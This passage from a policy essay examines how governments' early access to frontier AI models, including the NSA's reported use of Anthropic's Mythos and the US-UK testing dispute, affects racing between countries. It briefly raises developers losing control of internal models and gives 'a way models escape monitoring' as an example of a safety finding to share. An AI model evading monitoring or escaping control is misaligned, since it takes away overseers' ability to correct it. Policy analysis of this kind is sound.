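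Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The United States built up quickly, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. Credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik spurred a race, because it showed the Americans that the two countries' satellite programmes were close. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the theory but can't test it, because they are two of only four examples, all hand-picked. The other two are South Africa's secret bomb and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

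An internal takeoff would probably make the race more decisive, because a small lead in automated research could soon become a large one. That would be the worst time for rivals to discover that they were nearly level. If progress still depended on a few unpredictable ideas, the race would be less decisive and openness would be safer.

However, risk rises if the loser's experiments are dangerous as well as the winner's, because each side then benefits less from its own caution. This applies to AI developers, since any of them could lose control of an internal model. The theory also doesn't account for agreements or for states choosing what to disclose, so it is little help in understanding a government that uses early access to negotiate.

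A slower race isn't necessarily safer, either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the risk of keeping a capable model in use, which accumulates every month, from the risk of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in capability. If keeping a model in use carries a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe, taking 18 months instead of 12 to make the same progress raises that cumulative risk from about 11% to 16%. Delay reduces total risk only if people use the extra time to make models safer by enough to outweigh this increase.

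### The NSA and a blacklisted company

The Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic in February 2026. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company lost its legal challenge in September, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

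The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, despite the blacklist, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The article appeared within two weeks of the model's announcement. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, a civilian agency, still lacked access.

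Later reports described more aggressive uses. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a claim that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Parts of the agency then lost access to the newer Mythos 5 because of White House limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In August, a Russian security website said the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks (Antipov, 2026, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*).

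These reports are the best evidence that early access can turn a model into a strategic prize. The NSA wanted Mythos enough to use it while its parent department argued in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. The Russian article also suggests that stories about secret use, true or not, can easily reach a rival.

But none of this shows that the NSA's access sped up a race. Anthropic had already publicly described what Mythos could do, so Russia and China had reason to worry before they heard that the NSA had access. The agency reportedly got the model as one of about 40 organisations that Anthropic had selected, not through a government testing programme. It was unclear in April how the NSA was using it, and most other users were looking for flaws in their own systems.

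### Limits on who could use Mythos

The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations over concerns about security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials including Sacks thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

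Fewer users meant fewer chances for criminals or foreign spies to get hold of the model, so the decision could have been sensible caution. The worry about computing power suggests that officials may also have wanted to protect the government's own use of a scarce tool. The public record doesn't show which motive mattered more.

Limiting outside access also doesn't slow research inside the company. It may speed that research up, because chips that aren't serving customers can run experiments. A government that responded to a worrying test result only by delaying a release could therefore make an internal takeoff faster and harder for the public to see.

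### The dispute over British access

Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models before release with developers' permission, but has no legal power to require access. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said this was because "they're American companies" and added that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

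The administration soon changed its mind. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the interruption lasted 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted (*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026)).

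The dispute shows that a government with early access may try to withhold it even from a close ally. The stated purpose was defensive, but other countries can't easily tell a defensive head start from an offensive one. While the United States repairs flaws that a new model has found, it also knows about the same flaws in everyone else's systems.

Shutting Britain out also hurt safety, because its institute has found several vulnerabilities in frontier models' safeguards. Still, the episode is weak evidence of how China would react to being excluded, since China doesn't have this access to lose. The quick reversal suggests the policy was never firmly settled.

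### Designing access to avoid a race

Officials can choose who receives early information, what kind, and who else learns of it. The table gives the likely effect of each choice.

| Choice | Likely effect on a race | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian recipient | Slows it, because the agency has no operations to use the model in | Less experience of foreign espionage |
| Intelligence recipient | Speeds it, because the agency can use the model against rivals | Allies and rivals may suspect every test |
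| One government | Speeds it if others fear they are falling behind | Fewer experts check the results |
| Several governments | Slows it among the members | More places for secrets to leak |
| Capability scores | Depends on how close the rivals are | Can reveal that overtaking is possible |
| Safety findings | Slows it, because others can avoid the same accident | Some findings hint at what the model can do |
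| Results shared with rivals | Slows a lopsided race and speeds a close one | A government can't take the information back |
| Results kept secret | Prevents a close rival from reacting, but leaves a weak one guessing | Makes agreements harder to verify |

American officials disagree most about whether civilian or intelligence agencies should get early access to models. In May the administration considered having the Pentagon test models used by federal, state and local governments (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026)). Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" to deny intelligence agencies early access but also wanted the Commerce Department to have a say, according to Machine Brief's *White House's AI Plan*, a summary of Washington Post reporting.

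Separating testing from use could make Himes's position safer. CAISI could hold the model and run the tests, with NSA specialists working in CAISI's facilities to assess the model's hacking skills and the risk of theft. The law could forbid the NSA to keep a copy or use the model in operations until the developer released it to partners. The NSA could also estimate how far foreign developers trail, a crucial factor in both race models that CAISI can't estimate alone.

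Britain could help to bring in other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that its institute is well placed to act as a neutral intermediary because it belongs to neither AI superpower. For example, it might tell both the American and Chinese governments about a way models escape monitoring without revealing whose model did it or how well that model scored. For this to work, China would have to believe the institute was independent, which is harder when American officials can interrupt its access with a single request.

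A government should decide in advance to share serious safety findings every time, whatever the state of the race, and to disclose capability scores to a rival only as part of an agreement. If it published scores only when it was far ahead, to discourage rivals, they would soon learn to read its silence as a sign that they could catch up.
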